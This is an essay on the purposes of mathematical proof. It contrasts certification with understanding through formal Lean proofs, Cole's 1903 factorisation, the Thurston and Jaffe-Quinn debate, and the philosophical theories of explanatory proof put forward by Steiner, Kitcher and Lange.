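# Understanding versus certification as the purpose of mathematical proof

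## What a proof certifies and what it explains

A mathematical proof shows that a statement, called a theorem, follows logically from assumptions that mathematicians already accept. This certifies that the theorem is true, and better proofs also help the reader understand why. For most of the history of mathematics, the same written argument served both purposes, and there was little reason to separate certification from understanding. That changed once computers could check proofs, and the distinction became pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to produce machine-checked proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

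### Proofs on paper

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives a small example. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, in fact in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². The theorem is that this always happens: if two numbers are each a sum of two whole-number squares, so is their product. To prove it, call the numbers a² + b² and c² + d², multiply them, and regroup the terms:

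(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can expand both sides and see that they agree, whatever a, b, c and d are. This proves the identity, but Avigad, a philosopher and logician, still finds the result mysterious because the calculation doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from.

A second proof uses the numbers a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm of a + bi. Since i and −i obey the same rules of arithmetic, swapping one for the other throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct. The mirror image of a product is therefore the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Sums of two squares are exactly the norms, so the theorem follows. The odd-looking formula comes from ordinary multiplication, since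 (a + bi)(c + di) has real part ac − bd, and its coefficient of i is ad + bc.

Both proofs certify the theorem equally well, but the second also gives the reader a method that extends to other cases. Replacing i with a square root of −2 in the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form (3 × 11 = 33 = 5² + 2·2²). Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof like this one explanatory, but few mathematicians would deny that it explains more than the first.

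Proofs in journals are much longer than these, and they are deliberately incomplete. The author writes for specialists, skips the steps they can fill in, and cites earlier papers for the rest. One or two referees then judge whether the argument holds. On the standard philosophical view, which Avigad sets out, such a proof is correct if it guarantees that a complete derivation in formal logic exists. But complete derivations can be enormously long, and a single error ruins them, so it is hard to see how a few pages of prose could be good evidence that one exists. Avigad answers that readers' confidence comes from understanding the proof, not from running the formal check in their heads. If he is right, certification on paper depends partly on understanding.

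A proof can certify a theorem without explaining it. Mathematicians often verify a proof line by line and still feel that they have missed something. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most readers want more than correct steps, and ask "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another".

### Proofs for a machine

In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in a fixed logical language, down to the axioms and basic rules of inference, so that a program can check it. Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check such a proof by hand, but the number of steps makes it a job for software, called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians; Rocq, formerly Coq, is another.

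Someone who uses a proof assistant first writes a formal statement of the theorem in the assistant's language. A person, search routine or AI prover then supplies instructions such as "apply this earlier result" or "split into two cases". The software expands these into a full derivation, and a small program inside it, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Trust in the proof depends on the kernel, which should reject a bad derivation however unreliable the source of the instructions. Proofs can also build on earlier results. By Hales's count, Lean's main library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite.

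Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, compares proofs to directions from A to B. Ordinary directions ("turn left at that street") teach a walker the route. A Lean proof is more like instructions to lift the left foot, move it six inches, lift the right foot and avoid the pebble. A walker who follows them exactly arrives without learning anything about the route. The analogy fits the finished derivation best. People can also organise formal proofs into readable lemmas, and some do so with great care.

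Length makes formal proofs even harder to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and is some 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its system had generated in 11 days. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof says that his computer ran out of memory before it could finish the check. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

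*Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which announces a public registry for Lean proofs, lists three things that a person who has not read the proof still needs to know: that the software accepts the proof, that the proof adds no extra axioms, and that the formal statement means the same as the theorem its authors describe in words.

Software can deal with the first two, provided that the kernel is sound, which it has not always been. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), cites two reports from August 2026 on kernel bugs and says that AI agents are very good at finding such weaknesses. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. One of the four has a formal proof of consistency, which AI models wrote under a human expert's supervision. This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and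 the proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Still, a false theorem would now have to get past several separately written programs.

Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem is harder to delegate to a computer. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Xena post shows a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts those two lines as a valid statement, though no proof of them could pass. It is more worrying when a careless definition makes a statement easier to prove than the real theorem, because a proof can then pass every check without establishing the intended result.

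For many theorems, a competent reader can compare the two versions in a minute. For others, formalizing the definitions is itself a research project. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of mathlib. The Xena post also covers a large batch of AI-generated papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

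Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes theorems that Lean has verified. But he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That seems correct, but it applies just as much to the journal theorems that mathematicians cite without having read the proofs, and a Lean check has the advantage that a sceptic with a big enough computer can rerun it.

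### Cole's factorisation

A formal proof is one kind of certificate, an object that lets a checker confirm a claim without knowing how anyone found it. Certificates are much older than proof assistants, and the best-known one in number theory is a single multiplication.

On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a professor at Columbia University, presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society in New York. A short account by the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, has him speak not a word. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one part of the board, moved over, and multiplied two other numbers:

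2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The two results agreed. Years later Cole said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". The story of the silent lecture may be embellished. ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) traces it to Eric Temple Bell, Cole's doctoral student and later a popular writer on mathematicians' lives. Anyone can still check the arithmetic on paper in an hour.

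Mathematicians already had good reason to think that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers. Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) credits the French mathematician Édouard Lucas, whose calculations pointed that way. But Lucas's method could show that a number has factors without finding any. The online draft *How Cole factored 2^67* observes that believing the result therefore meant trusting that somebody else had made no slip in a long computation, which was no longer necessary once Cole gave two factors.

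The two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 also don't show how Cole found them. He began with a table of "quadratic remainders", numbers that some perfect square leaves over when divided by 2⁶⁷ − 1. Each entry rules out about half of the possible factors, so two dozen entries cut sixteen million candidates down to one or two. Cole sifted every number up to sixteen million this way and found nothing, because the smaller factor is about twelve times larger than that. He then searched for half the sum of the two factors, since each suitable entry in the table leaves only about a quarter of the possibilities for it. The product of the factors equals the square of half their sum minus the square of half their difference, so knowing the half-sum is enough to find them. Cole narrowed the half-sum to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384, tried further entries, and arrived at x = 287, which gives 381,015,982,504.

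The multiplication doesn't show how Cole found the factors. A lucky guess would have put the same two numbers on the board, and the result would have been just as certain. Even Cole's paper is hard to follow. It leaves out how he built his table, and *How Cole factored 2^67* calls it "perfectly clear only if you already know what is being explained".

Cole's multiplication proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite but doesn't explain why. When the exponent is itself composite, there is an explanation. For example, 15 = 3 × 5, so 2¹⁵ − 1 equals (2³)⁵ − 1. Since x − 1 always divides x⁵ − 1, 2¹⁵ − 1 must be divisible by 2³ − 1 = 7. The same argument works for every composite exponent, but it doesn't apply to 2⁶⁷ − 1 because 67 is prime.

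Goldberg makes the same complaint about a certificate from July 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which Goldberg dates to 1884, was roughly that a map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map whenever a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a few lines long and anyone can check it, but Goldberg thinks "it doesn't really teach us anything". Goldberg made that judgement within about two months of the counterexample, and somebody may yet find a good explanation of why it works. Such an explanation would be further mathematics and would not make the certificate any more certain.

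### What else people want from a proof

Michael de Villiers and Gila Hanna, who both study how people learn mathematics, distinguish several functions of proof. A proof can verify that a statement is true and explain why it is true. It can also lead to the discovery of new results, arrange known results into a system of axioms and theorems (systematisation), and pass mathematical knowledge from one person to another (communication).

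Discovery is perhaps the least obvious of these. If you join, in order, the midpoints of the sides of a kite (a four-sided figure with two pairs of equal neighbouring sides), you get a rectangle. The usual proof relies on the fact that the joining lines are parallel to the kite's diagonals, which cross at right angles. It doesn't use the equal sides. A reader who notices this can see that the theorem holds for every four-sided figure with perpendicular diagonals, which measuring kites would never have suggested.

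A certificate is useful for verification. It helps a little with communication, since readers learn that a claim is true, though not how the result was found. A formal proof in a shared library does more for systematisation than most journal papers do, because the software records exactly which results depend on which. Certificates usually do little for explanation or discovery, since there is often nothing in them to generalise, as with Cole's product.

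"Understanding" is hard to define, and a feeling of insight is poor evidence of it. Avigad proposes to treat it as a set of abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means to understand complex analysis will list problems a student can solve and theorems the student can apply correctly. Similarly, a person understands a result if they can explain why it holds, adapt the argument when the assumptions change, and use its ideas on other problems. Such understanding comes in degrees, and other people can test for it. Avigad deliberately leaves open whether the abilities belong to a student, a research community or a neural network. An AI prover might therefore understand its own proof quite well, but that would not help the person who receives the proof unless they also gained some of those abilities from it.

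William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, argued in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding more than certification. People who must oversee AI provers better than themselves are in a different position, because they have to judge, correct and direct what these systems produce. It is unclear whether certification alone is enough for that.

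## Thurston's two fields: foliations and three-dimensional geometry

Thurston's argument for understanding began as a defence of his own conduct. In July 1993, the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn complained in *Theoretical mathematics* that mathematicians were presenting speculation as established fact, and they cited one of Thurston's best-known theorems as one of their cautionary examples. (Topology is the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending.) Both had watched string theorists make striking mathematical claims without proofs, and they saw some mathematicians starting to do the same.

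### The case for labelling speculation

In physics, theorists and experimenters are separate professions. Jaffe and Quinn thought mathematics might be heading for a similar split between people who guess and sketch, which they called "theoretical" mathematics, and people who prove. They did not want to ban guessing, but they wanted authors to label it by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally by putting a warning word in the title. They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever supplies the rigorous proof.

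Jaffe and Quinn base their rule about credit on their account of how speculation stops work in a field. If a famous mathematician announces a theorem with only an outline of the proof, anyone who spends two years making it rigorous gets credit only for filling in the details of somebody else's theorem. Had the result been announced as a conjecture, the same work would have counted as proving it. Careful people therefore stay away, and nobody is sure which parts of the outline to trust. Jaffe and Quinn thought this had happened with Thurston's geometrization theorem, which he had delivered with "beautiful but insufficient hints". For many investigators, they wrote, it became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

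### Thurston's question

Thurston (1993) replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, which the same journal printed in 1994. He says that asking how mathematicians prove theorems assumes that progress consists of proved theorems, so he asks instead, "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" He notes that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want the list. He thinks the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem showed the same wish for understanding as well as an answer.

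Thurston criticizes what he calls the definition-theorem-proof model, in which mathematicians start from some basic structures and axioms, pick out statements that might be true, and look for a chain of deductions that settles each one. The model doesn't explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn add speculation to it, which helps explain this, but Thurston thinks they still measure output, as if mathematicians had to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He measures success by whether people can think more clearly and effectively afterwards.

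To show what he means by understanding, he takes the derivative, which every calculus student meets as the rate at which a function changes. He lists seven ways to think of it:

- a ratio of infinitely small changes
- a set of rules for symbols (xⁿ becomes nxⁿ⁻¹)
- a logical condition on limits
- the slope of a tangent line
- a speed
- the best straight-line approximation near a point
- what you see when you look at the graph under stronger and stronger microscopes

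Most of the differences between these ways of thinking about the derivative disappear once somebody writes them out as formal definitions, but they still matter to the person doing the thinking. For example, the absolute value function, which leaves positive numbers alone and removes the minus sign from negative ones, has a graph with a corner at 0. The corner looks the same at any magnification, so anyone with the microscope picture sees at once that there is no derivative there. The symbol rules don't make this obvious. Thurston then jumps to number 37 on the list, which involves "the Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", and remarks that "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation".

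Such images are hard to convey on paper. One specialist can often explain a new proof to another in the same subfield in a few minutes, with gestures and drawings. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, and as a paper it fills 15 or 20 pages that take a colleague hours or days to work through. Thurston concluded that mathematical knowledge resides mainly in a community of people and that written documents play a supporting role.

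### Foliations

Thurston then describes two fields that he had changed, the first of which is the study of foliations. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. A foliation fills a manifold with thin layers, called leaves, much as pages fill a closed book. In a 1974 lecture, Thurston defined a foliation as "a manifold made out of a striped fabric".

Some manifolds have foliations and others don't. The surface of a doughnut can be covered with parallel stripes that never break, but stripes on a sphere always break somewhere. A number called the Euler characteristic separates the two cases. For a surface cut into polygons, it equals corners minus edges plus faces, which gives 0 for the doughnut and 2 for the sphere. In 1976 Thurston published a proof that every closed manifold with Euler characteristic zero, in any dimension, has a foliation whose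 leaves are one dimension smaller than the manifold. Ohshika and Papadopoulos write in *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) that within five years he obtained all the general existence results people had hoped for.

Mathematicians then left the study of foliations. Some told Thurston that they were advising students to avoid it, or had received that advice themselves, because he was "cleaning it out". He denied that the subject had run out of good questions and gave two other reasons for the departures. The first was that he had published the most important theorems in what he calls a conventional, formidable style, for readers who already shared his background. He had also included remarks such as "the Godbillon-Vey invariant measures the helical wobble of a foliation", which most readers found mysterious. (The invariant is a quantity attached to certain foliations.) This writing made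 the subject hard for newcomers to enter. The second reason was that he had supposed his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have theorems of their own to prove.

A simpler explanation, given in the American Mathematical Society's obituary, is that the area "seemed to be finished" because Thurston had answered most of the important open problems. Much of the independent evidence comes from France, then the world centre of the subject. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019) gathered recollections from colleagues there in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*. The paper also says that Thurston solved all the major problems, and that the foliation group at Orsay, near Paris, eventually disappeared as a result.

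But their material also supports Thurston. In his 1976 paper, he called for further work and admitted that his method made the foliations hard to picture. Valentin Poénaru recalls that several mathematicians tried to explain the 1976 theorem to the Orsay group and all got stuck before the main point, until the topologist Bob Edwards gave lectures that made it clear. There were also more results to find. A seminar in Lille kept working on foliations from 1976, and one of its members, Gérard Duminy, proved a general theorem about when the Godbillon-Vey invariant vanishes. From this evidence, I think the loss of the famous problems did most of the damage and the hard papers made it worse, but nobody has measured either effect.

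### Three-dimensional manifolds

In the mid-1970s Thurston turned to three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look locally like the space around us but may close up on themselves in complicated ways. He conjectured that every such space can be cut in a standard way into pieces, each with one of eight types of geometry. This geometrization conjecture includes the Poincaré conjecture, then about 70 years old, as a special case. Two or three years later he proved the geometrization conjecture for Haken manifolds, a large class of manifolds that can be cut up along suitable surfaces. This was the theorem that Jaffe and Quinn complained about.

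Hardly anyone was prepared for Thurston's proof. The most important of the eight geometries is hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and most topologists considered it an obscure side branch. Thurston said that "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". To share it, he wrote notes for his graduate course at Princeton and mailed a new instalment every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. In France, colleagues photocopied the chapters and left them in an office at Orsay that visiting mathematicians had to pass through to sign papers. At a summer workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, he explained the proof to specialists from several fields. Some parts took two minutes to explain to the topologists and an hour to explain to the analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse.

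He was also slow, partly on purpose, to publish all the proofs he knew, which left theorems for other people to prove. By his account, a thriving community grew up. The French recollections support this, with a run of doctoral theses at Orsay and Paris in the 1980s and a seminar in Strasbourg, named after the notes, that was still meeting in 2019. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002–2003 using Ricci flow, a technique from analysis that smooths out a space's curvature. The last step therefore came from outside Thurston's own methods, as he had written in 1993 that it probably would.

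But the notes were hard to follow. Readers kept telling Thurston that they were inspiring and beautiful, and that a seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section. A seminar at Orsay on his related theory of surfaces was stuck on one construction for more than a year, until he gave its organisers the right hint during half an hour together in the Swiss Alps in 1978. Michel Boileau heard him lecture on a later theorem in 1984 and says he understood the ideas only thirteen years later, when he and two colleagues began writing out a complete proof. Complete proofs of the Haken case took almost 20 years to appear, according to *Rereading Thurston*, a column on a Duke University site that relies on Wikipedia for this claim. Meanwhile, mathematicians quoted the theorem, partly because of what Thurston calls their "experience and belief in me". A reader who wanted to check the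 result without joining the community had some reason to call it a roadblock.

In *Wittgenstein and Thurston on Understanding*, the philosopher Corfield treats the dispute as one about a leading mathematician's responsibility to a field. Jaffe and Quinn say this responsibility is to provide complete proofs. Thurston accepts that he has a responsibility but says it is broader, because he also had to help other people reach the frontier of the field.

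### How much the comparison proves

The two stories fit Jaffe and Quinn's theory badly. Mathematicians left foliation theory even though Thurston had published his main theorems there with proofs. Many took up three-dimensional geometry during the years when his proof of the Haken theorem was only partly documented.

But they don't establish Thurston's theory either. He compares two cases from memory, in an essay written to defend himself, and the cases differ in much more than how well he explained things. The big questions in foliations had been settled by 1976. In three-dimensional geometry, the central conjecture stayed open for another quarter of a century, so newcomers had a famous problem to work on. Hyperbolic geometry also offered problems to mathematicians from several neighbouring subjects. Thurston also attracted more interest by then, with a chair at Princeton, a Fields Medal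 in 1982 and many gifted doctoral students.

Thurston's two fields differed in the opportunity for credit as well as in how much he explained. In foliations he explained little and proved most of the theorems himself, while in three-dimensional geometry he explained a great deal and left theorems for others to prove. A mathematician who wanted only to publish would therefore also have left the first field and joined the second. To separate this motive from the desire for understanding, we would need a case in which somebody explained everything well and left nothing to prove, and the essay doesn't have one. The French recollections help a little, because members of Thurston's audience describe wanting the ideas for their own sake, but these writers are admirers contributing to a tribute volume of sorts decades later.

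### What Thurston said about rigour and formal proof

Thurston tried to prevent an easy misreading of the essay as an attack on rigour, writing that he was "not advocating any weakening of our community standard of proof". He wanted mathematicians to take more care to make their proofs clear and simple, so that any weakness would be easy to find. He also was not criticising people who made arguments more formal. He called the computer formalisation of mathematics a "very worthwhile project" and expected interactive programs for it to become part of a mathematician's normal working environment "in not too many years".

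Thurston did add that "for the present, formal proofs are out of reach and mostly irrelevant", a view informed by his experience with programming. He thought that formalising one small argument wasn't especially hard, but that every definition involved choices, and thousands of choices would have to fit together. Mathematicians would have to rewrite all the old papers they rely on, and would spend much of their time on "international standards commissions".

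Formal proofs are no longer "out of reach." In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor list well-known theorems with formal proofs, including the fundamental theorem of algebra (2000) and the prime number theorem (2008). Since then mathlib has become something like the common standard that Thurston thought would be so painful to agree on, and even Fermat's Last Theorem now has a formal proof. Thurston had used that theorem to show how well human checking works. He observed that after Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, its high-level ideas convinced experts that it was basically correct long before anyone could check the details.

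The details had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. The experts were right about the approach but had believed an incomplete proof, so both sides could cite the example as support.

"Mostly irrelevant" is harder to judge. Hanna and Larvor say that the remark is no longer true, if it ever was. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, worked with a proof assistant so that he could stop worrying about mistakes. And when Hanna and Larvor were writing, human checking had failed to produce agreement on Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about sums of whole numbers, because very few people outside his circle understood his methods. That is a failure of what Thurston called "good human processes", though he would have predicted it for a theory whose author hadn't managed to spread his ways of thinking. None of this contradicts Thurston's main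 claim in the passage, that the proofs people can understand are the ones that matter most to mathematicians.

### The other replies

Fifteen other mathematicians and physicists replied to Jaffe and Quinn alongside Thurston. The geometer Michael Atiyah was among the most hostile. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, he said that they offered a "sanitized view" that would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He gave the example of William Hodge, whose proof of his most famous theorem was faulty. Better analysts repaired the proof, but Hodge kept the credit because the idea had been his.

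Others in the same collection were less sure about Thurston. Armand Borel disliked Jaffe and Quinn's proposals and wanted no prescriptions from anyone, but he agreed that a lack of solid proofs had harmed Italian algebraic geometry and thought it was probably harming Thurston's programme too. Saunders Mac Lane thought Jaffe and Quinn were too lenient toward speculation. He recalled comparing working methods with Atiyah in Riyadh. Mac Lane began by getting the definitions right, whereas Atiyah thought hard about something vague and reached the definitions last. They agreed only on where the work should end, and Mac Lane held that "it is not mathematics until it is finally proved."

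The replies also disagree about how much a mathematician must understand before using a result. Thurston had learned as a student that he could cite generally accepted theorems without reading the papers. René Thom, whom Jaffe and Quinn had also criticised, felt it was unethical to use a result without understanding its proof, unless the aim was to refute it. Morris Hirsch, who had supervised Thurston's doctorate, mostly wanted certification for results outside his own field. He was happy to learn of them from short announcements and was sure he would never read the full proofs. He wanted a clear statement, some idea of the method and "some independent reassurance of correctness".

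The physicist Albert Schwarz gave an example that supports Thurston's case better than anything in Thurston's own essay. Gauss found by calculation that the length of a certain curve agreed, to many decimal places, with a kind of average of two numbers. He could have kept calculating until no reasonable person doubted it. Instead he looked for a proof, and in the process discovered properties of elliptic functions that, Schwarz says, were much more interesting than the original coincidence.

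Jaffe and Quinn answered their critics in December 1993 in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. The section on Thurston is friendly, though they take him to be recommending less emphasis on rigour, which he had expressly denied. Their better argument is that Thurston could pick up a subject from conversations because he was "a mathematician of extraordinary power", so he should be careful about generalising from himself. The historian Jeremy Gray had made a related point, that people who work far from the main centres suffer most from unreliable claims. Jaffe and Quinn extended this to people far away in time, who have only the written record. Their objection is strong because very few people could learn from Thurston in person, and nobody has been able to since his death in 2012, even though half an hour with him in the Alps was worth more than a year of seminars.

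### Arguing from a famous mathematician

Thurston's essay has been far more influential than the other replies. Hanna and Larvor count over 900 citations in Google Scholar across its four printings, but they are uneasy that writers on education and philosophy often quote a sentence or two as if a great mathematician were reporting what all mathematicians think. They reply that Thurston was defending himself against the serious charge of claiming theorems he hadn't proved. They also think his argument is narrower than it sounds. Everyone agrees that understanding is desirable. Thurston needed to show that a community must sometimes learn a new way of thinking before anyone in it is competent to referee the proofs. This applies when one person is far ahead of everyone else, and has little to do with a school class learning long-established mathematics.

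Their other objection, for which they have some data, is that no single mathematician can speak for the rest. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate how well twenty adjectives described a short proof taken from a collection of famously elegant ones. The respondents fell into three groups with quite different opinions, and most scored the proof below the midpoint for beauty. In a study by Inglis and other colleagues, 109 mathematicians judged whether a proof in elementary calculus was valid. Twenty-nine said it was, and the 80 who said it wasn't gave three different reasons.

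The second result is uncomfortable for anyone who trusts human checking, although, as Hanna and Larvor note, the respondents may have read quickly, and they worked alone. Thurston's claim was about what a community gets right after discussion. Neither survey covered the purpose of proof, so the evidence that mathematicians disagree about it comes from their own statements. John Harrison, who works on formal proof, wrote in 2008 that the traditional social process is "an anachronism to be swept away by formalization", which is nearly the opposite of Thurston's view. Thurston might not have minded the disagreement, since he opened his essay by warning readers not to assume that mathematicians share a uniform theory and practice of proof.

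## One divisibility fact, two proofs: what makes a proof explanatory

Thurston wanted proofs that people can understand, but his essay doesn't define which proofs qualify. Philosophers have been looking for a definition since at least 1978, when Mark Steiner proposed one for explanatory proofs, which show why their theorems are true. Philosophers argue mostly from small examples, and one of the best can be followed with a pocket calculator.

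### Sixteen numbers on a calculator

The digits 1 to 9 on a calculator form a square, with 7, 8 and 9 in the top row and 1, 2 and 3 in the bottom row. You can make a six-digit number by typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in order, and then typing them backwards. The bottom row gives 123321, or 321123 if you start from the right. The left-hand column, from the top, gives 741147. There are eight such lines, and each can start from either end, so there are 16 numbers. All of them are divisible by 37.

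The fact comes from an unsigned note in *The Mathematical Gazette* of December 1986. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, compares two ways of proving it. The case-by-case proof is a list of divisions:

123321 = 37 × 3,333

321123 = 37 × 8,679

and so on for 14 more lines. Anyone can check the list, and afterwards there is nothing left to doubt.

The algebraic proof starts from the fact that three keys in a line are evenly spaced. Along a row the digits change by 1 each time, along a column by 3, and along the two diagonals by 4 and by 2. Call the first digit a and the step d, which is negative if the digits go down. The three digits are then a, a + d and a + 2d, and the number typed is

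100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a

Collecting the terms gives 111,111a + 12,210d, which equals 1,221(91a + 10d). Since 1,221 = 3 × 11 × 37, the number is divisible by 37. For 123321, a and d are both 1, so 91a + 10d is 101. For 951159, a is 9 and d is −4, so it is 779.

The algebra shows that the result has little to do with the calculator, though it doesn't make the result any more certain. The keys 1, 3 and 5 don't lie in a line, but the digits are evenly spaced, so 135531 must also be divisible by 37 (it is 37 × 3,663). Someone who had read only the case-by-case proof would have to do a seventeenth division to find that out.

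The algebraic proof explains less well why the common factor is 37, which appears only at the end, when we factorise 1,221. A different grouping helps. Both 111,111 and 12,210 are multiples of 111, so every calculator number is a multiple of 111, which is 3 × 37. A proof can therefore explain one aspect of a theorem (that all 16 numbers share a factor) better than another (that the factor is 37).

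### Steiner and Kitcher: dependence and unification

*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) quotes Steiner's definition of an explanatory proof. For Steiner, such a proof makes it evident that the theorem depends on a "characterizing property" of whatever the theorem is about, meaning "a property unique to a given entity or structure within a family". If you put a different member of the family into the proof, the theorem should fail, and you should be able to see how the theorem changes as you vary the object.

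One of his examples is a proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But a square contains an even number of factors of 2, so a² has an even number and 2b² has an odd number, and the two can't be equal. The same argument works for √3 if you count factors of 3. It fails for √4, as it should, because √4 is 2.

The calculator numbers fit this definition very well. The family is all six-digit numbers made from three digits followed by the same three backwards. If the third digit differs from its evenly spaced value by e, the number changes by 1,100e. Since 37 doesn't divide 1,100 and e is between -18 and 18, the new number is divisible by 37 only if e is 0. For example, 124421, where e is 1, leaves a remainder of 27. The theorem therefore depends on even spacing. The case-by-case proof makes no reference to spacing, so it fails Steiner's test.

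Other theorems fit Steiner's account less well. The philosophers Michael Resnik and David Kushner replied to him in 1987 with the intermediate value theorem. By this theorem, a continuous curve that starts below a given height and ends above it must reach that height somewhere in between. They thought the standard proof explains the theorem if any proof explains anything. But if you replace the real numbers with the fractions, the proof fails, and no related theorem takes the original's place. Lange makes the same objection with a symmetrical trapezoid, in which two crossing lines have equal lengths because folding the figure down the middle lays one on top of the other. An asymmetrical trapezoid has no such fold line, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

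Steiner's wording suggests a partial defence, since he asked for the theorem to collapse. The intermediate value theorem is false over the fractions, because x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2, but no fraction makes it zero. A reader can see from this that the proof relied on the real numbers having no gaps. But Steiner also wanted the reader to see how the theorem changes, and here it only fails. If collapse alone were enough, nearly every proof that makes real use of its assumptions would count as explanatory.

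Philip Kitcher defined explanation, in both mathematics and science, by how well an argument fits with everything else people know. On his view, a proof explains if it follows a pattern in the "explanatory store", his name for the best collection of argument patterns. The best collection uses few patterns to cover many facts, and each pattern tightly limits the arguments that can follow it. The algebraic proof plausibly qualifies, because writing a number's digits as letters, expanding and collecting terms also gives the familiar tests for divisibility by 9 and 11.

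Some dull methods are extremely general, which is a problem for Kitcher's account. Lange points out that you can prove a great many theorems in geometry, including the trapezoid theorem, by giving every point coordinates and working through the algebra, and that such a proof doesn't pick out the symmetry responsible for the result. Checking cases one by one is even more general. Kitcher's requirement of tight limits probably excludes "check every case", which is hardly a pattern, but it may not exclude coordinate geometry, where the instructions are quite specific.

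Lange also objects that we can tell the algebraic proof explains more just by reading it, without considering what else its pattern could prove. Kitcher could answer that people can recognise an explanation without knowing what makes it one, just as they can recognise water without knowing chemistry. But he would then have to explain why readers are so good at recognising explanations, and Lange's explanation of this is simpler.

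### Lange: the feature that strikes the reader

According to Lange, when we ask why a theorem is true, we are asking where some striking feature of it comes from. A proof explains the theorem if it derives that feature from a similar feature of the set-up. The striking feature of the calculator numbers is that all 16 share a factor. The algebraic proof derives this from something else that all 16 share because of how we made them, namely even spacing. The case-by-case proof checks each number separately, so the shared factor looks like a coincidence.

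His best example is a coin problem from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A computer picks a random number p between 0 and 1, and somebody makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and flips it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2,001, and it is the same for 0 heads, 700 heads or any other count. You can prove this with a page of calculus in which nearly everything cancels at the end. Zeitz thought this proof did not really explain the answer.

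The proof he preferred uses no calculus. In it, the computer also decides the flips, by picking 2,000 more random numbers and calling each one heads if it is smaller than p, the first pick. The number of heads therefore depends only on where p ranks among all 2,001 numbers. Since p is equally likely to have any rank, every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely.

Lange's theory also implies that some theorems have no explanatory proof. The decimal expansion of e begins 2.718281828, with 1828 appearing twice in a row. The repetition is striking, but none of the usual formulas for e has anything to do with base ten, so Lange concludes that it has no explanation. Other results have no striking feature at all, such as ∫₁³ (x³ − 5x + 2) dx = 4. Lange thinks it makes no sense to ask for an explanation of this result beyond a proof.

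One objection is that different features may strike different people. Somebody who wonders why the factor is 37, and not why there is a common factor, will find Lange's preferred proof rather magical and will want one that uses the fact that 37 divides 111. Lange accepts this, and says that extraterrestrials who noticed different features ought to regard different proofs as explanatory. But he denies that this makes explanation arbitrary, because once the feature is fixed, whether a proof uses it is a fact about the proof. This seems a good answer, though it means that nobody can say whether a proof is explanatory until they know what its readers found puzzling.

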